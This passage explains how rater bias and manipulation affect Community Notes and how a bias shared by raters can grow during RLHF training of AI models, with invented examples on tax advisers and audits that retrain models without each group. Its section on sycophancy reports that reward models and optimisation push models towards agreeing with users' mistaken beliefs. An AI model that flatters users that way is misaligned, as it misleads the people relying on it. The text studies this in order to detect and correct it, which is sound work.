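Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The rater's outlook is f_u and the note's slant is f_n, so their product is positive when the two match. The algorithm estimates all of these from the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. To be published, a note must have an i_n of at least 0.40 and a slant between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass several other checks.

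Suppose 90 raters with an outlook of +1 rate a note 0.8 above what their generosity would predict, and 10 raters with an outlook of −1 rate it 0.4 below. A simple average gives the note 0.68. In the formula, i_n + f_n = 0.8 and i_n − f_n = −0.4, so if we ignore a technical penalty, helpfulness (i_n) is 0.2 and slant (f_n) is 0.6. The note fails on both helpfulness and slant. Another 900 such ratings from the larger group would raise the simple average but leave these two estimates unchanged.

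Published notes are often accurate and useful. Laprevotte cites studies in which medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and in which notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45 to 62 percent. But *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that X published only 8.3 percent of the notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. One study it cites found that 74 percent of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed one, though many of the unpublished notes may have deserved rejection.

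Disagreement is only part of the reason, because the technical penalty also works as if every note began with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. A note whose real ratings average 0.5 above expectation therefore needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, while one that averages 0.6 needs 18. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed every other main test and found that a third would reach the threshold if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. Many never get them because raters move on to newer posts.

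Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of several notes X has already published. In a test on past data, this rule added 35,945 notes, which raters graded about as highly as the notes that only X's system had published. A company can avoid much of the problem more simply by assigning people to rate every item.

Determined raters can also block notes they dislike. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the algorithm stopped publishing any helpful notes once about 12 percent of raters consistently marked them down. Below that level, a filter removed most of these raters, but above it, the raters changed the consensus that the filter relied on. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) notes that X also has defences beyond the central formula, such as detecting groups of accounts that rate together, so the real system may be harder to break.

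### Using agreement to judge AI outputs

In an invented example, a developer asks working translators and linguists employed by the seller to judge 1,000 machine translations, half of them good. The translators approve 60 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad ones, while the linguists approve 95 percent and 40 percent. The two groups' errors are independent.

| | Good translations | Bad translations |
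|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 285 | 10 |
| Both reject | 10 | 285 |
| They disagree | 205 | 205 |

Each camp alone is right 77.5 percent of the time. When the camps agree, they are right 97 percent of the time, but they disagree on 410 translations. The developer should send those to disinterested experts. Treating them as failures would give the translators a veto, and dropping them from the training data would mean the model learned mostly from easy cases.

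The Community Notes formula can find camps even if nobody declares a stake, but those camps may be divided over something other than their stakes. Translators might disagree more about formal and informal style than about whether machines should do their work. The developer should check whether the estimated outlooks match the raters' declared interests. Requiring agreement across camps also can't correct a bias that both camps share, such as a preference for long sentences.

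### How a shared bias grows during training

Training a model on ratings can greatly amplify a shared bias that the combining rule fails to remove. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes, as a hypothesis to test, how this could happen when raters work under stress. The same mathematics applies to raters with a common stake.

Suppose tax advisers supply 20 percent of a developer's ratings and are 15 percentage points more likely than other raters to choose an answer that recommends hiring an adviser. If the other raters choose such answers half the time, raters overall choose them 50 + 0.2 × 15, or 53, percent of the time. A reward model that fits this rate scores those answers higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

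The last step of training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers but penalises it for moving too far from its starting point. If λ is the strength of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ). The table applies this formula to two answers that were equally likely before training and are otherwise equally good.

| Penalty λ | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers recommending an adviser |
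|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

A bias of three percentage points in the ratings can therefore produce a pattern that appears in most of the model's answers. Real training is less exact, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the size of the effect.

Hiring more raters with the same mix of stakes may not help much to measure the bias, because people who work under the same conditions tend to make similar errors. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their ratings have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is a guess, because nobody has measured that correlation among people who rate AI outputs.

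Developers often test a reward model by measuring how well it predicts ratings held out from training. If the same biased raters supplied those ratings, a reward model that has learned the bias will do better on the test.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) provide experimental evidence of this kind of growth in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt that contained a wrong suggestion, they generated 64 replies that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

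They then had a model draft several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more drafts made the final reply more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. Stronger optimisation therefore increases whatever the reward model favours, whether that is a bias or a real improvement.

Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps the behaviour from becoming more common than it was before this stage of training. For the tax assistant, software would have to detect recommendations to hire an adviser, which is fairly easy. Detecting a vague preference for a profession's way of writing would be much harder. The penalty could also do harm by preventing a justified increase in recommendations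 if the original model sent too few people to an adviser.

They also suspect that sycophancy is worse when the same person writes a prompt and rates the answers, since she may prefer answers that match her beliefs. They have not tested this, but a developer can easily give the two jobs to different people.

### Retraining without each group

The most direct way to find out how a group has influenced a model is to retrain it without that group's ratings. Two studies have made similar comparisons. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained pairs of models on the same questions and candidate answers. In each pair, one model received 90 percent of its simulated feedback from Democrats and 10 percent from Republicans, and the other received the reverse.

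On 160 new questions that divide the two parties, the paired models gave different answers 12 to 41 percent of the time, depending on the type of model. The average difference went in the expected political direction in all five runs of each type. For one type, large differences appeared even on topics the team had left out of training, so an audit should also test subjects in which a group has no stake.

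Ali and colleagues collected ratings from 1,095 people and used the same number from each group in a comparison. Equal numbers matter because a larger group would otherwise seem more influential just by supplying more data. Models trained on feedback from liberal, white and female participants scored 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points better on measures of emotional awareness or toxicity than models trained on feedback from conservative, Black and male participants, respectively.

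The 12 and 41 percent figures reflect both the feedback's effect and chance differences between training runs. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train pairs of models on the same mix of feedback to measure those chance differences. In a smaller test with one run per condition, the difference was 31.9 percent when the models learned from separate feedback and 3.8 percent when both learned from the whole population, which gives a rough idea of how much was due to chance.

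A developer auditing a tax assistant should therefore train several comparison models, each without a random set of ratings that matches the group's ratings in number and covers similar prompts. The developer then asks all the models the same 1,000 questions and has people check the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The results might look like this.

| Invented example: ratings used in training | Answers recommending a paid adviser | Correct answers |
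|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 46% | 81% |
| All but a random fifth (five runs) | 44–48% | 80–82% |
| All but those from practising advisers (a fifth) | 31% | 74% |
| All but those from retired accountants (a fifth) | 45% | 80% |

Using practising advisers' ratings raises the share of answers that recommend an adviser by 15 points, far more than chance would explain. It also raises the share of correct answers by 7 points, so removing the advisers altogether would make the assistant worse. The developer should first ask disinterested experts how many of the extra recommendations are justified. If most are not, it can keep the advisers' ratings and penalise unnecessary recommendations, or exclude the advisers only from comparisons where just one answer recommends hiring someone.

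This audit needs eight training runs, and more if there are more groups. A developer can save money by using a smaller model, or by retraining only the reward model and using it to choose among drafts. But types of model differed widely in Törnberg's study, which suggests that a result from one may not hold for another. When Törnberg's team trained two of the model types less intensively, the paired models differed on less than 4 percent of questions. A developer who uses less intensive training for the audit could therefore miss a bias that would be obvious in the released model, and should repeat any close result at full strength.

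Leaving out one group at a time can also miss a bias that several groups share. If tax advisers and the software firms that refer clients to them both favour the same recommendations, removing either group may change the result little because the other group's ratings are biased the same way. The developer should therefore remove them together as well as separately. If all the raters have the same stake, leaving out some of their ratings won't expose the bias, and the developer needs evidence from outside the panel.
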